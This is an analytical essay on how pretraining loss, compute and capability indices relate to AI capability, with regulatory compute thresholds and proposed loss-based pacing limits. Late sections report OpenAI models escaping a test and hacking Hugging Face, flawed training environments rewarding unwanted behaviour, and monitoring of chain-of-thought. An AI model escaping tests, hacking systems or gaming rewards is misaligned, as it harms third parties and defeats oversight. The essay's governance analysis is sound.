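To find out whether irregular tasks were rare, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested a collection of models in 2024. They checked how closely each score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or jumped.

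The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a conclusion, even though the models and their task scores stayed the same. Some of the models were trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description, the two groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed far better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models seemed better at a given loss on C4 and worse at a given loss on code.

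A second comparison used ten tasks that Gadre's team and another team had both studied. Lourie and colleagues measured every model's loss on the same text. The models included 200 saved versions of the second team's models, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one team's models improved along a clean curve, while the other's did not improve steadily. The teams had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend visible in one data set was missing from the other only because the models in that other set covered too narrow a range of losses.

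The BoolQ result is a minor concern, since it would also be hard to estimate climate sensitivity from three years of temperatures. Many of the models behind the 39% figure were tiny, and tiny models are close to guessing on many tests, so the figure doesn't apply to forecasts in general. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that the two projects may share hidden biases, and that better methods could make downstream laws more reliable. A developer who fits curves to its own models, using its own tests, should do better than 39%. An outsider who uses someone else's curve should be much less confident, because seemingly trivial changes can alter the curve's slope or even its direction.

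### The argument from compression

Pachocki makes a more general case for tracking loss. He argues that modern AI's intelligence comes mainly from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that the many other techniques developers use mostly harness it.

Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem. An efficient encoding gives short labels to likely tokens and long labels to unlikely ones. The shortest achievable average length, in bits per token, is the predictor's loss divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. OpenAI's test code would take 1.30 bits per token at GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904, and 1.00 at a loss of 0.69. To reach that lower loss, a model has to learn whatever regularities produced the code, including its syntax, what each function is for and how its programmer tends to solve problems.

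This is a good reason to expect lower loss to bring more ability, but not to expect any particular amount. The average weighs every token equally, so a model can lower its loss by 0.01 either by guessing variable names a little better everywhere or by understanding a rare and difficult algorithm that it used to get wrong. The second gain might matter much more.

Pachocki nevertheless predicted "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. An unreleased OpenAI model from November is already at 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' loss data. OpenAI would need another two and a half to four months to reach Pachocki's range at the 2026 rate of decline, or about one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier rate. It is easy to check whether a model's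 loss is in that range, but two people could look at the same model in 2027 and disagree about whether its capabilities are "transformative" and so whether the forecast came true.

Mowshowitz quotes a response to OpenAI's chart from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky said that not one person on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart's vertical axis. Taken literally, this is a little unfair, because OpenAI had kept the axis private and outsiders could hardly make predictions on it, but OpenAI did have the numbers. The best support for a forecast about a loss of 0.69 would be a record of correct forecasts, made at 0.85, about what would happen at 0.76. It is useful to know that groundbreaking mathematics began at around 0.76, but one threshold is not enough to predict where the next one is. Charney's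 panel, by contrast, gave its estimate of the warming per doubling of CO2 before most of the warming happened.

### Two slopes from the same chart

The data Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 allow a direct attempt at estimating sensitivity. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. 机器之心 lists the values, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives matching values for the older OpenAI models. The estimate is the gain in score divided by the fall in loss, expressed in index points per 0.01 of loss.

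| Pair of OpenAI models | Change in loss | Change in AECI | Points per 0.01 fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.904 to 0.876 | 127 to 137 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.904 to 0.904 | 127 to 142.5 | No fall in loss |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 0.904 to 0.902 | 127 to 149 | 110 |
| GPT-4.5 to o3 | 0.876 to 0.902 | 137 to 149 | Score rose as loss rose |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.902 to 0.761 | 149 to 176.4 | 1.9 |

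The slopes in the first and third rows differ by a factor of 30, even though both rows start from the same model. The figure of 110 is also imprecise, because the published losses have only three decimal places. The true difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003, which puts the slope anywhere from about 70 to 220. The score probably rose for reasons that had almost nothing to do with loss.

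From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 49.4 points and the loss fell by 0.143, a long-run average of 3.5 points per 0.01. Its closeness to the 3.6 in the first row is mostly a coincidence, because 22 of the 49.4 points came with o3, before the loss moved. The slope after o3 is only 1.9 points per 0.01, and even that includes the effect of a year and a half of further improvements in post-training.

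Epoch AI publishes its own index values, with error ranges, for the same older models, and they are all within about two points of Anthropic's figures. It scores GPT-4o at 128.3, GPT-4.5 at 137.2, o1 at 142.3 and o3 at 146.8. These values give slopes of 3.2 and 92, which changes nothing important. The error ranges matter more for the smaller slope. GPT-4o's range is 117.9 to 130.6 and GPT-4.5's is 131.4 to 139.3, so the difference between them could be well under 5 points or close to 20. The ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap, and o3 is more capable despite its higher loss.

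The relationship between loss and score also varies among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points, or about 24 points per 0.01 of loss. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011 and the score rose by 4.8 points, or 4.4 per 0.01. These two slopes can't be compared with OpenAI's, but they differ from each other by a factor of five. An internal model from August has a lower loss than the later Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

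Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that a model's loss usually indicates the minimum it can do, but not the maximum. This claim is weaker than a sensitivity estimate, but still useful. A developer can usually turn a very strong base model into a capable product, and may be able to do the same with a mediocre one. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a company has, or soon could have, a powerful system, but a high loss is weaker evidence that it doesn't or couldn't soon.

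The acceleration of 2026 provides another check. If 0.01 of loss were always worth 3.6 points, OpenAI's current rate of decline, 0.156 a year, would add about 56 points a year from pretraining alone. Epoch AI estimates the frontier trend at 16.6 points a year, and according to 机器之心, METR found that the capability index had not sped up nearly as much as the decline in loss. The later reductions in loss may be worth fewer points each, or the benchmarks may no longer register some of the improvement. Developers may also take time to turn a better base model into a better product. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November 2026, a rate of about 42 a year. This gives some support to the idea of a delay, although three models over three months are too few to establish a trend.

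### What post-training adds

The slopes disagree because post-training adds skill without changing the base model's loss. Reinforcement learning trains a model to use what it learned in pretraining by breaking a problem into parts, checking its work and trying another route when the first one fails. Training rewarded OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, for writing long chains of intermediate steps that led to correct answers. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has observed that this kind of reasoning does not reduce the model's perplexity.

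One model can also have several scores, depending on how long it reasons. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens and GPT-5.2 at the "xhigh" setting. A user who chooses a lower setting gets a less capable system with the same pretraining loss.

Because pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Over that period, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose 26 points, or about 9.6 a year, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 152.0 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

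Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this effect in 19 reasoning models from many companies. The models, whose weights anyone can download, were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. Ivanov calculated each base model's loss on text published after the models' training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the best open models' overall improvement of 13.3 points a year.

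Ivanov's study is probably the closest thing to a proper sensitivity study of the link between pretraining loss and capability. It separates the effect of loss from that of post-training, includes an error range, and gives much the same result whether Ivanov measures loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other text. So the worry that OpenAI's code-based figures make recent models look better than they are may matter less than critics suppose. The good fit also suggests that loss helps predict capability once the analysis includes a separate proxy for post-training.

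The stand-in is the release date, however, which doesn't itself cause any gain, so a company that did no reinforcement learning for a year would get none of the 6.9 points. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models, and it may be too low for them. GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart and differ by 22 points, a rate of about 24 points a year at nearly constant loss. Part of the gap between the two rates arises because all 19 models in Ivanov's sample already reason at length, so the sample leaves out the one-time gain from starting to do so.

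Climate scientists faced a similar problem with the other greenhouse gases and solved it with carbon dioxide equivalents. They work out how much a ton of methane adds to the Earth's energy balance over a chosen period, usually a century, and state the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect. The choice of period is debatable, but scientists who use the same period get similar answers.

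The loss equivalent of post-training would be the fall in pretraining loss that produces the same gain in capability. For the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, the slope of 3.6 gives an equivalent of 0.06, and the slope of 1.9 gives 0.11. Both show that reinforcement learning had a large effect, since the whole step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 lowered loss by only 0.028. But the two estimates differ by nearly a factor of two, and neither would hold for other tasks. Developers aim reinforcement learning at work where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, so its loss equivalent would be much larger there than for, say, judging the quality of an essay. A strong base model could also gain more from the same reinforcement learning than a weak one, in which case no fixed conversion between the two would exist.

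### Do capability indices and time horizons repair the link?

Because loss misses so much, one alternative is to measure finished models directly. Capability indices and time horizons do this, and they capture gains from every source at once.

Both have risen quickly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, with the change around April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% around October 2024. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. It later estimated that the time horizon of recent models doubled roughly every three and a half months, which is more than tenfold a year. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,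 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Measurement gets harder as models improve because testing a time horizon of several weeks requires tasks that take skilled people several weeks, and testers have to pay people to do them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data from four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. Progress had accelerated on the general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described these three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a single jump between them and growth two to three times as fast on the reasoning line. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this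 is because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning has not focused on. A change may also have been too hard to detect, because the test had only about a year of earlier data.

All of these figures are rates of change over time. The planet has been warming by about 0.2 °C a decade, but that rate depends on how much coal people burn, whereas climate sensitivity does not. Similarly, the rate of 16.6 index points a year comes from a period when companies were spending more each year on hardware, hiring researchers and inventing reasoning models. It doesn't show how much capability would rise if spending stopped growing or a government limited training runs. Epoch AI says that larger amounts of reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and the reasoning format itself all arrived within a few months of each other, which makes their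 contributions hard to separate. Several of its accelerating curves also predicted the later scores well, so even the shape of the trend is uncertain.

### What an index point is worth

Another weakness of the index as an outcome is that nobody can say what a point means. The zero and the unit size are conventions, which is harmless in itself, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an earlier scale, it put the pace of the frontier at about 0.6 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is about 13 points on the current scale.

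The spacing between scores is a more serious matter. Epoch AI's mathematics index, which resembles the general one, uses a method from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a question with a = 1, going from 50% to 73% correct counts as one unit of ability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. The formula makes these steps equal. If Epoch AI had used the bell curve instead, which is equally respectable and would fit most data about as well, the second step would be 80% as large as the first. More lopsided curves would change the spacing further. Two analysts using different curves could therefore agree about every test result but disagree about whether progress had sped up.

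Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change that gives Epoch AI's scores better-founded error ranges and lets it compare models directly. This helps determine which of two models is stronger, but it does not settle how far apart their scores should be, because the error ranges are calculated assuming the formula is correct.

Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so o3 remains ahead of GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. That reversal is more reliable evidence against a simple link between loss and capability than the ratio of 110 to 3.6, which depends on the scale's spacing.

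Different indices also measure different mixes of skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's had diverged. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. If so, a model that improves mainly at programming will gain more points on one index than on the other from the same fall in loss.

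Hours of skilled work are easier to interpret than index points, but researchers usually plot the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. On that scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from 50 hours to 100, although the second step is 50 times larger on a linear scale. Which scale better reflects what a model could do in the world depends on how people use those hours.

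### Capability per unit of compute

Putting compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date would answer the calendar objection. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well language models perform as agents and tests them on past data. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, either a combined score from many benchmarks or a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers, and then convert it into a score on the task. This general measure takes the place of loss in the older two-step method, and unlike loss it can reflect the effects of post-training.

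Epoch AI's published scores also allow a rough calculation for models that share a training recipe. Meta trained the Llama models in each generation on about the same amount of text, so within a generation, training compute is roughly proportional to model size.

| Models | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI | Gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10 times | 19.2 | 19 |
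| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8 times | 9.6 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8 times | 2.7 | 3.5 |

A tenfold increase added 19 points in one case and 3.5 in another. A smaller gain at larger scale makes sense, because loss falls by less with each tenfold increase, and the larger models in each family were already closer to the limit of what they could learn from their data. But the estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the smallest Llama 2 model runs from 68 to 103, and the ranges for the two largest Llama 3.1 models overlap almost completely. The early climate estimates were less uncertain, since Charney's panel could say that the true value was probably within a factor of three.

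Gopher and Chinchilla are another useful pair, because DeepMind trained them with about the same compute. Chinchilla scores 111 on Epoch AI's index and Gopher 104, again with wide and overlapping ranges. The whole difference came from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, so the capability gained per extra operation is undefined for these two models. Loss does reflect the improvement. The scaling law puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.05 lower than Gopher's, so a 0.01 reduction in loss would correspond to about 1.4 points.

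Such improvements now seem to matter more than the size of the training run. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. Outsiders had generally assumed a higher figure. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have produced most of the recent gains, so the total compute of a training run is a much weaker indicator of capability than pretraining loss is. Compute is still essential for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, but much of it is used outside the run that produces any one model. Epoch AI has combined its index with estimates of training compute to try to determine how much of the frontier's improvement came from larger runs and how much from better software. Such a split applies only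 to the period it covers. If algorithms keep improving at the recent pace, a 2024 estimate of the index points gained per tenfold increase in compute will be too low for a model trained in 2027.

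## Compute and loss thresholds in forecasts, law and pacing proposals

People can set a compute threshold and treat models above it differently without knowing how much more dangerous a model becomes with each tenfold increase in compute. Forecasters use such a threshold to estimate when a certain kind of AI will become possible, and legislators use one to decide which developers have legal duties. Since November 2026, AI companies have also been discussing a threshold for pretraining loss, at which they would stop until safety research catches up.

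Setting a compute threshold requires less knowledge than estimating a sensitivity parameter. Legislators only need to believe that models above the threshold are more likely to be dangerous than models below it, whereas economists setting a carbon tax need an estimate of the harm from each ton emitted. But a good choice of threshold still depends on how risk changes with compute near it.

Climate scientists can calculate a threshold because they know roughly how much warming each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. Suppose the goal is to keep eventual warming below 2 °C, and carbon dioxide is the only influence. The concentration can double to 560 ppm if sensitivity is 2 °C, but the limit is about 370 ppm if sensitivity is 5 °C. Those sensitivities are the ends of the IPCC's "very likely" range, so the range fixes the threshold to within a factor of about 1.5. The AI thresholds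 are instead based on things such as estimates of how much computation brains perform, or the size of the largest models when a law was written.

### Biological anchors

The most elaborate attempt to locate a compute threshold is a 2020 draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to estimate when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such system existed to extrapolate from, but biology had produced general intelligence at least once, so Cotra estimated in several ways how much computation that took and called each estimate an anchor.

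The lifetime anchor treats training as equivalent to growing up. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds. The evolution anchor counts the operations performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. If about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them tiny, and each performed about 10⁴ operations a second, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds is about 10⁴¹.

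Three further anchors start from machine learning. They assume a model that uses about as much computation per second as a brain, and estimate its training compute as

operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

Scaling laws give the number of examples. The middle factor, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting a word takes a second or so, but it may take years to find out if a business plan was any good. Cotra used three ranges, with upper ends of about 17 minutes, 12 days and 32 years, and each step up multiplies the compute by about a thousand. The last anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

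| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one human's upbringing | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within minutes is enough | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Parameters match the genome's information | 10% |
| Evolution | Training has to repeat natural selection | 10% |
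| None of these | More compute than any anchor implies | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and the combined distribution covers most of that range. By comparison, the climate threshold above was uncertain by a factor of 1.5.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Cotra was forecasting a date and compute grows exponentially. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would cover all 17 orders of magnitude in 17 years. Cotra assumed much slower growth and got a median of about 2050, with substantial probability decades earlier and later. The forecast therefore depended as much on how fast companies would increase effective compute as on where the threshold was.

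In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that engineers don't build minds the way evolution did, so the computation that biology used is a poor guide to how much a different method needs. He also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 and had expected human-level machines by about 2010. His argument is a strong objection to reading any single anchor as an estimate. It is weaker against Cotra's use of the anchors. Because the right comparison was unknown, she spread probability over a very wide range, though a range that wide rules out very little.

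In 2022, Cotra moved the median earlier, to about 2040. One reason was a lower capability threshold, since an AI that could automate AI research might be enough to trigger the rest of the transformation. Cotra also thought it more likely than before that training with short feedback loops would suffice.

Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years now looks too cautious. Patel and Han estimate that better data and recipes bring a gain of 1.9 times a year, which would halve the requirement about every 13 months, although they measured this on very small models. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure is about a hundred times the lifetime anchor and far below the anchors with most of the weight. Whether any of these models is transformative depends on how strictly one reads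 the definition. Cotra's report gave requirements for the algorithms of 2020 and expected them to fall, so these models don't refute it. But if the requirement falls at an unknown rate, a compute threshold gives no clear warning of when AI will meet the requirement.

### Compute thresholds in law

A legal threshold is easier to set, because legislators don't have to claim that anything in particular happens at that level. In October 2023 President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that most state bills still use 10²⁶ as their reference point and that European negotiators also used it as a benchmark.

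The usual reason given for 10²⁶ is that it was more compute than any known model had used at the time, so the reporting duty would begin with the next generation. The European Union chose 10²⁵, which was roughly the scale of GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market. Both thresholds were based on the scale of models in 2023, not on an estimate of the harm that a model of that size could do.

| Rule or proposal | Compute line | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
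|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulators can also designate smaller models | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Lower line for models trained on biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | At least $100 million of compute | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for a "large" developer | In force since January 2026 |
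| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10²⁵ | AI revenue over $500 million, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Published in June 2026 |

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. CSIS notes that an early version of California's SB 53 had a weaker provision of this kind, which legislators dropped. It would have let the state's attorney general propose, but not impose, rules for smaller developers.

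CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's database had three models above 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those estimates, the European rules covered about eighteen models, while SB 53 covered only three, from two companies.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly see them as an easy first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that most AI models are small and harmless, so testing all of them for dangerous abilities would be wasteful. A compute threshold exempts nearly all developers with little effort, and regulators can then examine the rest more closely to decide what those developers must do.

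California's criteria for revising its definitions also favour compute. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if a rule will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two, whereas a capability index can only score a model that has been built. A developer planning to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens can multiply the two numbers together, then by six, to estimate 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations before buying any hardware.

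The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss important risks. Smaller models were already beating much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers were finding ways to improve a model's answers after training. If governments used compute at all, Hooker wanted them to adjust the thresholds as the field changed and to use more direct measures of risk as well. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 that year, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security",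 according to the veto message quoted by CSIS.

This can happen through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the compute. A draft of New York's RAISE Act had a separate clause for distilled models with a compute cost of at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped the clause because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which a rule naming only distillation would miss.

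Better training recipes also weaken a fixed compute threshold, even if no one tries to avoid it. If a unit of compute achieves 1.9 times as much each year, then three years after Biden's order, about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations achieve what 10²⁶ did at the time, and a model can have about seven times as much effective compute before it reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic proposes, would roughly cancel the drift so far, but the next three years would undo most of the correction. Differences between companies are even larger. On Magic's figures, two models trained with the same compute in the same year could differ by a factor of about fifty in effective compute, and the law would treat them alike.

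### Claude models below the line

The critics' best evidence is McCandlish's statement that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) dates the statement to 4 December. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so McCandlish's figure would not be comparable with the law's threshold if it covered only pretraining.

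backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the announcement, reports a clarification that the figure does include post-training. Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not "frontier models" as California defines the term.

That doesn't necessarily exempt Anthropic from the law, because a single model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. In the same thread Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training runs, points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. Nesov's guess for Fable 5 is 3 × 10²⁶.

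McCandlish thinks progress could speed up further, even without much larger training runs, as AI takes on more of the research. Regulators should therefore look at what models can do and how much they speed up research, as well as the size of single training runs. McCandlish also said the compute threshold had kept an incident at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test and hacked the site. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed.

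Anthropic backed 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed the lower threshold of 10²⁵, with the revenue or spending test to exempt small companies and a government agency reviewing the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds. A company asking for a rule that would bind it more tightly is somewhat more credible than one asking for an exemption. The revenue and spending tests favour small developers, but they would exempt none of Anthropic's main competitors.

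The announcement also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Most companies keep the number secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that publishing even this much had a downside. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in pretraining and, after the announcement, considered a figure about four times lower. That difference is enough to move a model across the threshold in California's SB 53. Nesov also notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as the more precise 16-bit kind. The law counts both the same, so a developer who switches to 8-bit training can reach the threshold sooner with the same hardware.

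Errors of this size matter more for treaties than for reporting duties. Some proposals for an international slowdown rely on inspectors watching every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN cites Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the reasoning that nobody could exploit them without a cluster that inspectors monitor. If frontier training takes less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that a pause could not last as long.

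Nesov is less alarmed. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the methods found since then are about three times as efficient, matching it today would still take 10²⁶, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. So the most capable systems may still require the largest clusters, although these inputs are guesses. The gap between the compute those systems need and what smaller clusters can supply does change, and anyone designing a treaty that depends on compute needs to know how large it is.

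### Pachocki's common limits

Pretraining loss avoids one of these problems, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss just as a larger training run does. In the November post where he published OpenAI's loss data, Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to exceed each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

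*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length. In it, Pachocki adds that loss could serve as a shared benchmark no matter how much of the development work AI has taken over. Pachocki does not know which new capabilities the range of 0.68 to 0.70 will bring. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

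Unlike the compute thresholds in law, this limit has a condition for lifting it. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stop at an agreed loss and continue only after a separate kind of research had succeeded. SB 53 places requirements on developers above 10²⁶ operations but does not require them to stop. Pachocki's proposal rests on the assumption that going further without better monitoring is too risky, which is weaker than an estimate of how much harm each 0.01 reduction in loss would cause. Some people dispute that assumption for reasons that have little to do with loss.

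Mowshowitz collected the first reactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field would agree on common limits. Cotra, who now works at METR, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes. Another METR employee was unsure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

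*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare across companies, are not tied to the evaluations that would guide decisions, and do not reflect advances made outside pretraining. The fourth difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the floor for OpenAI's test code is 0.65, a model at a limit of 0.70 has little left to gain from pretraining, but if the floor is 0.40, it could still improve a lot.

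Davidmanheim focuses on how a common loss limit would affect different companies. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces per word, which lowers the average loss per token, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the adjustment, since measuring loss per byte on a shared test set would remove the effect. Davidmanheim objects more to how the proposal came about, on the grounds that a company that wants a fair common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs correcting.

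### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool that helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan thinks any limit should aim to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, where AI systems build better AI systems and nobody can check them. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out three drawbacks of basing such a limit on loss.

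Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect the capabilities a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which is more capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. The second objection is that a company could make its measured loss look worse without weakening the model, which is why Larsen and colleagues think a limit would need either good faith or competent auditors.

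The third objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Reinforcement learning trains models on practice tasks with automatic rewards, called environments, and a flawed environment can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

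A limit on one input could therefore increase the total risk. This would happen if the extra reinforcement learning added more risk than the pretraining it replaced would have, but nobody has measured either. Anthropic's incidents show that flawed environments can cause trouble, but not that a company under a loss limit would be worse off than one free to expand both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Competition already pushes companies to do as much useful reinforcement learning as they can, so the limit may add less of it than Kaplan fears.

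Compute and loss have opposite blind spots, at least as SB 53 and Pachocki use them.

| Measure | Registers a better pretraining recipe | Registers more reinforcement learning | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, as in SB 53 | No | Yes | Yes |
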